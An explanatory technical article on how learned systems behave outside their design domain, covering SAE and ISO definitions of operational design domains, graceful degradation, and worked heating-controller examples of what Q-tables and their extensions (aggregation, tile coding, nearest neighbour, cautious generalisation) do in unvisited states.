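# Learned systems outside their design domain: why Q-tables fail on unseen inputs, how deep networks differ, and how to test near the edge

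## What are a design domain and graceful degradation?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Its design domain is the range of conditions its designers intend it for, such as the pavements of one town for a delivery robot or small offices for a heating controller. Eventually the system meets a condition outside that range, or one inside it that never came up in training, and it usually still produces an output. Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as conditions worsen, and failures stay detectable and limited. A brittle system's performance holds up to some limit and then collapses.

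### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving scores, shows the problem in its simplest form. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) describes a basic loop in which an agent (the learning program) receives the state of its environment and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that reflects how useful the step was. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to discover which sequences of actions collect the most total reward.

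A cart moves along a warehouse corridor divided into equal cells, one of which contains a charging dock. The state is the cell the cart is in, and the actions are "left" and "right". Every move earns a reward of −1 until the cart reaches the dock, so shorter routes score higher. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. For example, "always go right" is a good policy if the dock is to the right of the cart.

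The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action there and acting well afterwards. Suppose the dock is two cells to the right. Going right costs one move and leaves one more, so its Q-value is −2. Going left costs one move and leaves three, so its Q-value is −4. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, here "right". Most methods also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1; with γ = 0.9 the two values become −1.9 and about −3.44. In symbols, the best achievable Q-values satisfy

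Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over whatever chance the environment contains. The value of one state depends on the values of the states after it, so an error in one place can spread to others. A Q-table holds one separate number for each pair of state and action, and a simple update rule nudges each number towards this equation whenever the agent visits the pair.

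### Where a system is meant to work

The automated driving industry has the most exact version of the idea, which it calls the "operational design domain". The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is an automated vehicle that may operate only within a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. The vehicle leaves its domain if it drives off the base, runs after dark or exceeds 25 mph, even if it still drives well. The domain is a specification and can be wrong about what the system can do, so the system may work outside it or fail inside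 it.

Whether a system has left its design domain can also depend on how long a condition lasts. Another of SAE's examples is a motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature can steer by its map or by the vehicle ahead, and SAE does not necessarily count this as an exit from the domain. If the lines stay faint for longer, the feature asks a person to take over.

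*Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out how developers should specify a domain. They describe scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic and the vehicle itself. They state limits in measurable terms, such as "rainfall under 2.5 mm per hour" instead of "light rain only". Limits may depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain, which puts 60 km/h inside the domain only in dry weather. A domain that includes a general attribute also includes everything the standard lists beneath it, so if a developer writes only "rainfall", the domain covers cloudbursts as well as drizzle.

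ISO distinguishes the design domain from the conditions in the place where the vehicle is deployed and from the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. It also acknowledges that, in practice, no written domain will cover every attribute or event in the real world. Any deployed system will therefore encounter something its designers did not specify.

### What training actually covers

A design domain is specified before training. It differs from the training distribution, which consists of the conditions that the process generating the training data can produce and how often it produces each. Coverage, which differs from both, is the part of the design domain that training actually visited.

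The military-base vehicle shows how the design domain, the training distribution and coverage differ. Its developer might train it in a simulator that draws a random time between ten in the morning and four in the afternoon and a random speed up to 35 mph. This simulator never produces seven o'clock on a summer morning, which is in the design domain, but it can produce a speed of 35 mph, which the domain excludes. The simulator might also produce hail once in a million runs. If the developer makes only a hundred thousand runs, hail at noon is in both the domain and the training distribution, but it is most likely missing from coverage because no run has produced it.

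An unseen state is any state that never occurred in training. An out-of-distribution input is one that the training process would produce rarely or never. The two overlap, but many unseen states are ones that training could easily have produced. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Procgen, a suite of video games in which a program builds each level from a number. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. Almost every test level is new to the agent but comes from the same generator as the training levels.

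An unseen state can lie in a gap inside the design domain, like the early summer morning, or just beyond the edge, like the base ten minutes after sunset. It can also lie far outside, like a public motorway in snow. Jeen tested both a gap and an edge using simulated bodies, training agents on bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values and testing them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. If a designer had declared the range from 0.5 to 1.5 as the domain, the test at 1.0 would fall in a gap, with training experience on both sides, and the test at 2.0 would fall beyond the edge, with experience on only one side.

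Even careful training can leave gaps. If ten features describe the conditions and each has ten settings, there are ten billion combinations. An agent that visited a new one every second would need more than three hundred years to see them all. A broader domain makes full coverage harder. ISO treats the domain of a level 5 vehicle as unlimited, but the vehicle's training data will always be finite.

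A gap is also harder to notice than an exit. ISO expects an automated vehicle to compare current conditions with its stated domain, so that it can slow down, hand over control or stop when it is about to leave it. This comparison can detect the exit at sunset, but it can't detect the gap in the early morning because early morning is a permitted condition.

### Input, dynamics and task

The kind of change matters as much as its size. Kirk and colleagues use driving to distinguish several kinds. Weather and lighting change the observation, which is what the agent receives through its sensors. The road surface changes the dynamics, which is how a state and action lead to the next state. A different destination changes the reward, and with it the task.

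When only the input changes, the world works as before and the right action stays the same. For example, low sun may wash out the camera image, but the bend in the road is still in the same place. The difficulty is that the system must recognise a situation it already knows from a signal it hasn't seen before.

The dynamics can change while the input stays the same. Thin ice may look like wet tarmac, but the car takes much longer to stop under the usual braking. Similarly, if the floor of the cart's corridor becomes slippery and half of all moves fail, reaching a dock two cells away takes four moves on average, so the true Q-value of "right" (without discounting) drops from −2 to −4. The stored value of −2 is then wrong, although "right" is still the better choice. On a real road, the ranking of actions may also change, since a driver on ice has to brake earlier.

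A changed task can reverse the ranking. If the dock moves to the far left of the corridor, the greedy policy drives the cart away from it, even in cells that the agent visited thousands of times. The table has an entry for every state, but the agent learned those entries with the dock in its old position. High coverage of states therefore does not by itself make a system robust, because Q-values also depend on the dynamics and the reward under which the agent learned them. A passenger or dispatcher will normally tell a car its new destination, as Kirk and colleagues assume, but no one tells it when black ice has changed the dynamics.

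Real conditions rarely fit into just one of these categories. Rain blurs the camera image, makes the road slippery and, under a rule like ISO's, lowers the permitted speed. If driving gets worse in a test that simply adds rain, the tester can't tell which of these changes caused it.

### Graceful degradation, from broken parts to strange inputs

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing, where the problem is a failed component. A fully fault-tolerant system keeps working at the same level after the failure, as when a building with a large enough generator keeps its normal power supply during a grid outage. If the system degrades gracefully, it keeps working at a lower level, with dimmer lights and slower lifts. Engineers can achieve either result by adding spare parts, isolating the broken part, or taking the majority output of several units. For example, if four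 processors output 5 and a fifth outputs 6, the system discards the 6 and flags the fifth processor for repair.

Very little of this carries over when every component works and the cause is an unfamiliar input. A self-test passes because there is no fault to find. A spare does not help if it is a copy, because five identical copies of a learned policy, given the same strange image, will all vote for the same wrong answer. Someone also decided that the lifts should slow down and the emergency lights stay on, whereas a learned policy's behaviour in a state absent from its training is a by-product of that training that nobody chose.

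SAE International defines the fallback as the response when normal automated driving cannot continue, after either a relevant system failure or an exit from the design domain. A radar that stops detecting objects is a system failure. SAE's example of an exit is a feature built for motorway traffic jams, which needs a human driver once the traffic clears. The feature is then outside its domain, even though every sensor works and most people would call the road easier. The two causes can also occur together, as when a dirty lens, which is a hardware problem, gives the policy an unfamiliar image.

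Brittleness is easiest to see on a graph of performance against severity, which is how far a test condition has moved from normal on a stated scale. As severity increases, a gracefully degrading system's performance declines gradually, while a brittle system's performance stays level and then drops sharply. The invented figures below give the percentage of trips that two vehicles complete.

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
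|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A (graceful) | 96 | 90 | 82 | 70 | 55 | 39 |
| Vehicle B (brittle) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 30 | 6 |

Both vehicles average 72 per cent, so they look equal if only the mean is reported. A tester who stopped at severity 3 would prefer B at every level. B may well be the better vehicle up to that point, and it is the one to buy if conditions never get worse. But B's results give no warning of failure. An operator can see A's results getting worse from severity 1 onwards, whereas B looks perfect until one step before it fails on most trips.

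The shape of a curve, and so whether a system looks brittle, depends on how the severity levels are spaced. If the step from level 3 to level 4 takes rainfall from 2 mm to 20 mm per hour, B's cliff could be a slope that the tester sampled too coarsely.

### Keeping performance up, and failing safely

Degradation is graceful only if performance declines gradually and failures stay detectable and limited. Maintaining performance in unfamiliar conditions is different from failing safely once performance is lost. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

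SAE similarly treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and notes that a system that can perform one cannot necessarily perform the other. The usual goal of a fallback is what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach this condition by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. SAE also allows a vehicle to operate temporarily outside its domain while it carries out the fallback, so the fallback may have to work in the same conditions that the main system could not handle.

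A vehicle can easily have one property without the other. If it drives well after dark but can't detect that it has left its domain, it maintains its performance but has no fallback when it stops driving well. A vehicle that pulls over at every odd shadow fails safely but is nearly useless. The usual scores don't distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones, because a count of completed trips scores both an orderly stop and a crash as zero. At severity 4, vehicle A doesn't finish 45 of every 100 trips, and the curve would look the same whether all 45 ended in orderly roadside stops or in collisions.

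## What does a Q-table do in a state it has never visited?

A Q-table returns the initial values the programmer set, usually zeros, for any state that training never reached. The machine's next action then depends on details of the code that few people think about, such as the order of the actions in a list.

### Each update changes one entry

A heating controller for a small office is a convenient example because its whole table fits on a page. The state e is the room's temperature minus its target, in degrees, so e = −2 means the room is two degrees too cold. The controller has three actions, listed in the order "heat", "off", "cool", which change e by +1, 0 and −1. After each action it receives a reward of −|e′|, where e′ is the new state. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The developer trains the controller in a simulator that clips e to the range from −3 to 3, so heating a room at 3 leaves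 it at 3.

Q-learning, the standard way to fill in a Q-table, repeats one calculation. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The Q(s, a) on the right is the old estimate. The target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action currently in the table for the next state. The error is the target minus the old estimate. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

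Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent cools a room at e = 3. The room moves to e = 2 and the reward is −2. Every entry for e = 2 is still zero, so the target is −2 and the entry for cooling at e = 3 becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−2 − 0) = −1. The table's other 20 entries don't change.

A Q-table keeps its initial values for a state it has never visited, because each update changes only the entry for the state-action pair the agent has just tried. The update rule in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) has one branch with the formula for that pair and an "otherwise" branch that copies every other entry over unchanged. Lecture notes also titled *Q-Learning* describe those other values as "frozen". This is true however similar two states are. *Why Tables Fail*, a chapter of a draft web textbook, gives the example of tennis, where a table would have to learn separately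 what to do about a ball at position (10.1, 5.3) and a ball at (10.2, 5.3), even with the same velocity.

An entry's own initial value fades only when the agent visits that entry. With a constant step size α, the initial value has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ in the estimate after n visits. If α is 0.1, that weight is 100 per cent before any visits, 90 per cent after one, about 35 per cent after ten, and just under 1 per cent after 44. An entry that the agent has tried three times is therefore still mostly the programmer's guess, although it would appear as covered in a log of visited states.

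### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Watkins and Dayan proved that, under certain conditions, every entry of the table converges with probability 1 to the best achievable Q-value. The conditions are:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- Rewards stay within a fixed bound, and γ is less than 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
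- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the last condition. Their sum must be infinite so that the agent can correct any initial value, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that the corrections shrink enough for random noise in the rewards to average out. A constant step size of 0.1 meets only the first requirement, so the entries keep fluctuating in a noisy environment.

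The proof shows what happens to a state-action pair that the agent has never tried. Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each training step on a card, with its state, action, reward, next state and step size α. The cards are stacked in order on top of a bottom card that holds the table's initial values. To take an action in a state, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability α. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. Otherwise, the player throws the card away and searches further down. If the player reaches the bottom card, as always happens when the agent has never tried the pair, the player receives the pair's initial value and the game ends.

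The best expected score in this game equals the value that Q-learning has stored in the table at that point in training. For a pair with many cards, the chance of reaching the bottom is the product of all the (1 − α) terms. This product shrinks to zero when the step sizes add up to infinity, so the initial value no longer affects the score. An untried pair has no matching card, so the search always reaches the bottom and returns the initial value, even if the deck contains a billion cards about other pairs.

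Watkins and Dayan concede that infinitely many tries of each state-action pair "may be considered a strong condition", but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. They don't require each training step to start where the last one ended, so a developer can restart the simulator in any state that needs more visits. The guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training, so it doesn't bound the error after a million steps or cover the value of a pair that is never tried.

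The guarantee also doesn't extend from the simulator to the building. The clipped simulator has seven states and three actions, and an agent can try all 21 pairs any number of times. Every condition of the theorem then holds, and the table converges to the right values for the simulator, but the simulator's states don't include a real office at e = 4.

### A controller that heats a hot room

These are the values to which training converges, followed by the row for e = 4, which training never touched.

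| State e | heat | off | cool | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.9 | −5.61 | −5.61 | heat |
| −2 | −1 | −2.9 | −5.61 | heat |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.9 | heat |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | off |
| 1 | −2.9 | −1 | 0 | cool |
| 2 | −5.61 | −2.9 | −1 | cool |
| 3 | −5.61 | −5.61 | −2.9 | cool |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |

In the row for e = 3, cooling leads to e = 2 with a reward of −2, then to e = 1 with a reward of −1, and then to the target, where the losses stop. The total is −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9. Heating or doing nothing leaves the room at e = 3 with a reward of −3. The best value from there is −2.9, so both actions are worth −3 + 0.9 × (−2.9) = −5.61.

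The afternoon sun pushes the office to four degrees above target. All three entries for that state are zero, so the greedy policy has to break a tie. Many programs do this by taking the first item in the list, as NumPy's argmax does, and here the first item is "heat". Heating takes the room to e = 5, where the entries are also all zeros, then to 6 and 7. The controller cools correctly at 1, 2 and 3 degrees above target but keeps heating without end from 4 onwards.

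The correct values at e = 4 are about −13.14 for "heat", −9.05 for "off" and −5.61 for "cool", so the three actions are far from tied. The stored zeros also give a badly overheated room the same value as one exactly on target, since zero is the highest value anywhere in the table.

The same flaw does no harm when the room is too cold. At e = −4 the row is also empty, so the tie-break again picks "heat", which happens to be right and brings the room back to −3. A tester who checked only cold rooms would conclude that the controller works at temperatures beyond its training range. If the programmer had listed "cool" first, the controller would fail in cold rooms instead of hot ones.

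A Q-table fails the same way in a gap within its trained range as it does at e = 4, outside that range. If the office gets a finer thermometer and it reads e = 2.5, the table has no trained row to look up. Cooling has the higher value at both neighbouring states (−1 against −5.61 for heating at e = 2, and −2.9 against −5.61 at e = 3), but the lookup doesn't use neighbours. It returns zeros, and the same tie-break picks heating, which sends the room to e = 3.5, 4.5 and upwards.

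The simulator's limit also affects a row that training did visit. In the real office, heating at e = 3 leads to e = 4, so the correct value is about −9.05, not the −5.61 in the table. The greedy choice is still "cool", so nobody would notice the error from the controller's behaviour, but the table understates how much worse heating is at the edge.

### Other ways to program the lookup

If ties are broken at random, the temperature no longer climbs steadily. From e = 4 it rises, stays the same or falls with equal probability until it reaches 3, where the trained rows begin. It will reach 3 eventually, but in about one case in seven it first gets to ten degrees above target. If temperatures could rise without limit, the average wait would be infinite, because a few very long excursions dominate the average. From e = 2.5, random tie-breaking never leads to a trained row. Steps of one degree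 take the room only to other half-degrees, where every row is empty, so the temperature keeps changing at random even near the target.

Some programs store the table as a dictionary, which holds only the states that occurred in training. Looking up e = 4 then raises a missing-key error and the program stops. This is often better than a silent tie because someone can detect it, but whether it is safe depends on the equipment. If the heating unit holds its last command when the program stops, and that command was "cool", the office will go on cooling past its target, so someone has to arrange for the unit to switch off after a crash. Programmers who find the error a nuisance often use a dictionary that supplies zero for a missing key, but then the actions tie again and the program raises no error.

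Programs can also return a trained row that belongs to a different state. To save memory, some use a rule called hashing to turn each state into a slot number, and states that share a slot share their values. Suppose the program divides e by seven and uses the remainder. The states from −3 to 3 each get their own slot, but 4 shares a slot with −3. At 4, the controller therefore reads −2.9, −5.61 and −5.61 and heats, which is the right action for a cold room. It also heats at 5, where it reads the row for −2, and at 6, where it reads the row for −1. At 7 it reads the row for 0 and switches off, leaving the room seven degrees too hot. The error can't be detected from the values, because every row was fully trained and had a single best action.

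The same thing can happen even when the programmer didn't intend to hash. If a Python program stores the seven rows in a list and uses e + 3 as the position, e = 4 causes an error, but e = −4 gives position −1, which Python reads as the last row. That row is for e = 3, so the controller cools a freezing room and settles at −7.

Rounding is more reasonable. A program that rounds 2.5 to either 2 or 3 will cool, which is correct. Rounding works less well where the right action changes from one row to the next. If the program rounds halves away from zero, then at 0.5 it reads the row for 1 and cools the room to −0.5, where it reads the row for −1 and heats the room back to 0.5. It repeats this forever, and the reward doesn't reflect the wasted energy because the error is always half a degree. Smaller steps between rows would help, but the table would need many more rows. *Why Tables Fail* counts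 2,520 states for Mountain Car, a standard exercise with only two state variables (position and velocity), when the program rounds both to the nearest hundredth. Rounding and similar methods all add something that plain Q-learning leaves out, so whether they can properly extend a table is a separate question.

### Zero can be a high score or a low one

The effect of a zero entry depends on the other entries. An untried action with a value of zero looks at least as good as any real outcome when every reward is zero or negative, but worse than any real outcome when rewards are positive.

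Suppose the developer trains the controller on logs from an old thermostat that never heated a room at e = 3. The logs include that state many times, but never with that action. The entry for "heat" stays at zero, while "cool" converges to the correct −2.9. The greedy policy picks "heat" because 0 is higher than −2.9. The zero also affects other entries, because the update for any move that ends at e = 3 uses the highest value there. "Off" at e = 3 converges to −3 instead of −5.61, and so does "heat" at e = 2.

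Adding 10 to every reward, so that a step earns 10 − |e′|, doesn't change which actions are best, but it raises every correct value by 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. At e = 3, "cool" is now worth 97.1 and the untried "heat" is still at zero, so the policy cools. With the same logs and the same goal, the choice in this state has changed from wrong to right because of a constant that most developers would consider arbitrary. If the table has stopped learning, the constant makes no difference in the empty row at e = 4, because all three entries are zero under either reward.

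Whether the controller keeps learning after installation does matter. Suppose the office can't get hotter than e = 6, because heat leaks out there as fast as the heater supplies it. A frozen table heats the room to 6 and keeps it there. A table that keeps learning, with a step size of 0.5 and the original negative rewards, also starts by heating. But each poor result pushes the entry for that action below zero, and the policy switches to an action whose entry is still zero. It heats from 4 to 5 to 6, tries heating again, tries "off", and then cools to 5. At 5 and again at 4, it tries "off" and then cools, returning to e = 3 after nine steps in total.

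One pass isn't enough to correct the row. The three entries at e = 4 are now about −2.5, −2 and −2.8, so the controller will start with "off" on the next hot afternoon. The recovery also depended on the temperature having a ceiling. If the temperature could keep rising, each step would lead to another empty row, and the controller would keep heating while it corrected entries for states it had already left.

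With positive rewards, the learning controller never recovers by itself. Heating from 4 to 5 earns 5 points, which raises the entry for "heat" to 2.5 while the other two entries stay at zero. At the ceiling, heating still earns 4 points a step, so "heat" keeps the highest entry and the controller keeps choosing it. Reinforcement learning programs usually guard against this by making the agent take a random action some of the time, such as one step in ten, so the controller would eventually try cooling. In an office, these random actions cause some discomfort, but a vehicle can't safely learn about braking on ice by trying random actions.

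How quickly an empty row fills up depends on how the program sets its step sizes. In his notes on Q-learning, Humphrys gives each pair its own step size, which starts at 1 and falls with each visit to that pair. A pair the agent has never tried still has a step size of 1 after years of training, so its first visit completely replaces the initial value. If the program instead uses one step size for the whole table and has reduced it to 0.001 during training, the first experience of heating at e = 4 moves the entry from 0 to −0.005. That is enough to break a tie between zeros but is still far from −13.14.

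### Why the output carries no information from training

Most of the programs above output an action at e = 4, a state they had never visited, but training could not have informed that action. So the common claim that a Q-table "cannot respond" to an unvisited state is false if taken literally.

Suppose the controller is trained again in a simulator with its wires crossed, so that "heat" cools the room and "cool" heats it. The "heat" and "cool" values swap places in every trained row, which changes all of them except the symmetrical row for e = 0, and the greedy choices on either side of the target swap too. The row for e = 4 is still three zeros, and the tie-break still picks "heat". In a plain table with a separate row for each state, any two training runs that leave out a state produce the same row for it. If the action there turns out well, that is due to the initial values, the tie-break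 or luck. A designer can put knowledge into the initial values, but that knowledge doesn't come from training either. The hashed program fails differently, because its row at e = 4 comes from training in an unrelated state.

This problem affects any learner, not only a Q-table. Two offices could behave identically from −3 to 3 but differently above 3. In the first, heating warms the room at every temperature. In the second, a fault in the heat pump reverses "heat" and "cool" above 3. Training within the limits produces the same data with the same probabilities in both offices, so any method must learn the same policy for both. At e = 4 that policy will make the wrong choice in at least one of them, however much more data is collected from −3 to 3.

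Everyone would bet on the first office, but because of what they know about heaters, not because of anything in the data. Without an assumption that links states to one another, data about one state provide no information about another. If any of the three actions could be best in each of ten unseen states, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities, all consistent with the training data. Averaged over all of them, any rule for choosing actions is right a third of the time, which is no better than guessing.

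In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) compares memorising multiplication tables with learning how to multiply. Only a person who has learned the method can multiply a pair of numbers that wasn't in the tables. She also observes that researchers studying robustness to changed conditions typically have to state what kind of change they assume. For Q-values, the usual assumption is that nearby states have similar values, and *Why Tables Fail* identifies this smoothness as the property tables lack. Deep networks have their own built-in assumptions, which may not fit the environment where they are used.

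A table's lack of assumptions also helps when neighbouring states need opposite actions, as they sometimes do on either side of a cliff edge, because the table can store both without one affecting the other. The convergence proof for Q-learning relies on this separation, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the program represents its values in some other way. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore expect no generalisation from tabular Q-values, though they accept that a table could be accurate in every state that training can reach.

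### What it costs to visit every state

A Q-table has no useful values for states it has never visited, so one solution is to visit every state during training. This is easy for the heating controller, because widening the simulator's range to ±20 degrees produces only 41 rows, but it gets harder with more sensors. Ten sensors with ten levels each produce ten billion states, and even at 1,000 states a second, a simulator needs about 116 days to visit every state once. An eleventh sensor would raise this to more than three years.

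One visit per state is also far too few. Trying each of the three actions a hundred times in every state would increase the time from 116 days to about 95 years. The 116-day figure also assumes that the simulator never repeats a state. If it draws states at random, about 37 per cent of them, or 3.7 billion, will still be unseen after 116 days, and seeing every state at least once will take about seven and a half years on average. Storage is a much smaller obstacle. At eight bytes per value, the table takes up 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

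Real machines soon exceed these numbers. *Why Tables Fail* considers a robot arm with seven joints, each with its range divided into 100 positions. That makes 10¹⁴ states, and with ten actions the table needs 8 petabytes. At 1,000 visits a second, seeing each state once would take about 3,200 years. Camera images allow far more states. A single screen from an old Atari game consists of 100,800 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

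These totals overstate the problem, because most combinations of readings never occur. Sensors in the same room are correlated, so one thermometer is unlikely to read 5 degrees while its neighbour reads 40. If only one combination in a thousand can happen, the ten-sensor table shrinks to ten million states and a single pass takes less than three hours. But the developer then has to assume which combinations won't occur, and that assumption can be wrong. A broken thermometer can easily report 40 degrees beside a working one that reads 5, and if that state was left out of training, its row will contain only its initial values.

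## Can a table be extended to unseen states?

A programmer can extend a Q-table to unseen states by adding a rule that links them to visited ones. Each rule assumes something about the environment, and the table contains no data from the unseen states that could confirm the assumption.

### Grouping states into cells

State aggregation gives one row of values to a group of states. A visit to any member updates the row for all of them, so an unseen state gets learned values if training visited another member of its group. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) treats this as a smaller decision problem whose states relate to features of the original ones. Aggregation assumes that one action suits every state in a group.

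For the heating controller, the groups could be "too cold", "on target" and "too hot". If each update for "too hot" starts from e = 1, 2 or 3 at random, the row converges to −4.92 for "heat", −4.25 for "off" and −2.5 for "cool". The group has no upper limit, so the controller also cools at e = 4, 5 and 40. The hashed table also grouped states, but it put 4 with −3, which needs the opposite action.

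Coarse groups distort the values. If training visited "too hot" only at e = 1, cooling would always reach the target at once and be worth 0. If it visited only e = 3, cooling would always lead to e = 2, which is in the same group, so the controller would seem to lose two points a step forever, a total of −20. The correct values for e = 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −1 and −2.9.

Jaeger and Larsen prove in *Reinforcement learning for discretized Euclidean MDPs* that such bounds exist for any division into cells if costs and movements change continuously with the state. If the method discounts future costs, the bounds approach the correct value as the cells shrink. The analysis supports UPPAAL Stratego, a design tool that engineers have used for floor heating and heat pumps. In one example, an agent moved around a 2-by-2 square, and the learned values at three test points changed very little once the cells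 were 0.05 wide (1,600 cells). The theorem doesn't specify how small the cells must be in other problems.

Without discounting, using smaller cells may never make the table accurate. In Jaeger and Larsen's counterexample, a process that enters a cost-free zone can't leave it. But the simplified process can leave through a cell that straddles the zone's border, so its costs grow without limit however small the cells are. The theorems also assume a state space with fixed boundaries, and the learning method needs a simulator that can sample states within each cell. The theorems can therefore justify using a cell's row for an unseen reading of 2.5, but not extending "too hot" to a reading of 40.

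### Tile coding

Tile coding covers the state space with several overlapping grids, each slightly offset from the others. Every tile holds one weight per action, and an action's value in a state is the sum of that action's weights in the tiles containing the state. Updating one state therefore also changes the values of states that share its tiles. Tile coding is a simple form of function approximation, which computes Q-values from features using parameters shared across states. Tile coding assumes that nearby states have similar values, and the width of the tiles determines what counts as nearby.

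Suppose there are three grids, each shifted by one degree, with tiles that span three whole-degree states. States 3 and 4 then share two tiles, 3 and 5 share one, and 3 and 6 share none. The developer starts all weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps until they reproduce the 21 values in the trained table. Beyond the edge, the same weights produce these values:

| State e | heat | off | cool | Greedy choice |
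|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5.61 | −5.61 | −2.90 | cool |
| 4 | −3.92 | −4.60 | −2.51 | cool |
| 5 | −1.39 | −2.72 | −1.69 | heat |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |

The controller cools at 4 but heats at 5. Only one of the tiles at e = 5 has trained weights, and those weights depend on how the fitting procedure divided the value at e = 3 among its tiles. The room then warms from 5 to 6, where the tie-break rule selects "heat" again. Wider tiles would reach further, but neighbouring states would share more weights, making it harder to give them different values.

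### Copying the nearest known state

A nearest-neighbour rule gives an unseen state the values of the closest visited state. At e = 4 and e = 5, the closest row is e = 3, so the controller cools in both cases and brings the room back into its trained range. It also cools at e = 2.5, as it did with rounding.

The rule assumes that nearby states need the same action, which can be false depending on how distance is measured. Suppose two warehouse aisles run side by side with a shelf between them and join only at the left end. The charging dock is at the right end of the first aisle. Training covered all of the first aisle but only the left end of the second. When the cart starts in the middle of the second aisle, the nearest visited position is a metre away on the other side of the shelf, where the best action is "right". The cart copies that action and drives into a dead end. Measuring distance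 along routes the cart can drive would fix this, but the programmer would need a map of the warehouse.

Nearest-neighbour learning has guarantees, but they require dense data. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, studied learning in a continuous state space from a single unbroken run of experience. In a well-behaved environment with d state variables, an agent acting at random needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+3), where ε is the permitted error. With ten variables, halving the error multiplies the number of samples by about 8,000. They also proved that growth of at least 1/ε^(d+2) is unavoidable, so the factor would still be about 4,000 at best. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) uses the samples more efficiently and achieves the best possible dependence on ε.

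### Generalising cautiously

Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the data leave out a dangerous area. A robot had to cross a plane to reach a high-reward area, with a puddle of heavy negative rewards in the way. One dataset covered the plane with a grid of 203 by 203 starting positions, and a second left out the positions in the puddle. Fitted Q iteration, a standard method that here used randomised decision trees, steered the robot around the puddle when given the full data. With the second dataset, it drove the robot straight through the puddle because it in effect treated the unsampled area like the ground around it.

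Their own method went round the puddle with both datasets. The designer must state how much the reward and the next state can change per unit of distance between states (upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants). The method joins recorded steps into a chain, even if one step doesn't start where the last one ended, and adds up their rewards. For each gap, it subtracts the most reward that the remaining steps could lose because of it. The result is the minimum total reward those actions are guaranteed to earn, and the method chooses the sequence with the highest minimum.

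In the office, both limits are 1 because starting one degree hotter changes the reward and the next temperature by at most one. Suppose the developer has logs from the real office between −3 and 3 and plans three steps from e = 4, without discounting. The recorded cooling steps from 3 to 0 earn −2, −1 and 0, a total of −3. Starting one degree hotter can lower each of the three rewards by at most 1, so the method subtracts 3 and guarantees a total of at least −6. Cooling earns exactly −6 in the real office. Three steps of heating are guaranteed only −18, so the controller cools.

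The guarantee depends on the limits being right. To allow for a heat pump that might reverse above 3, the designer must raise both limits to 3, and the penalty for the same gap rises from 3 to 39. The controller still cools, but its guarantee is now −42. In the puddle test, the designers set the reward limit at about 1.4 million per unit of distance. A gap of 0.01 at the first of the 25 steps therefore carries a penalty of about 340,000 points, while the reward in the goal area is at most about 32 a step. Fonteneau and colleagues call their bound "rather conservative", but it was still good enough to rank the routes. The method also assumes a deterministic environment, so it can't yet handle the random slips of a real robot.

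### A default action or an average

A programmer can also write an action for empty rows by hand. The rule "cool above 3 and heat below −3" relies on the programmer's knowledge of heaters and works in a normal office. A simpler default, "off", stops the runaway heating but leaves the room at e = 4. A single default has to be acceptable in every unseen state, including those the programmer never imagined. For example, stopping is usually sensible for a cart in an aisle, but not for one on a level crossing.

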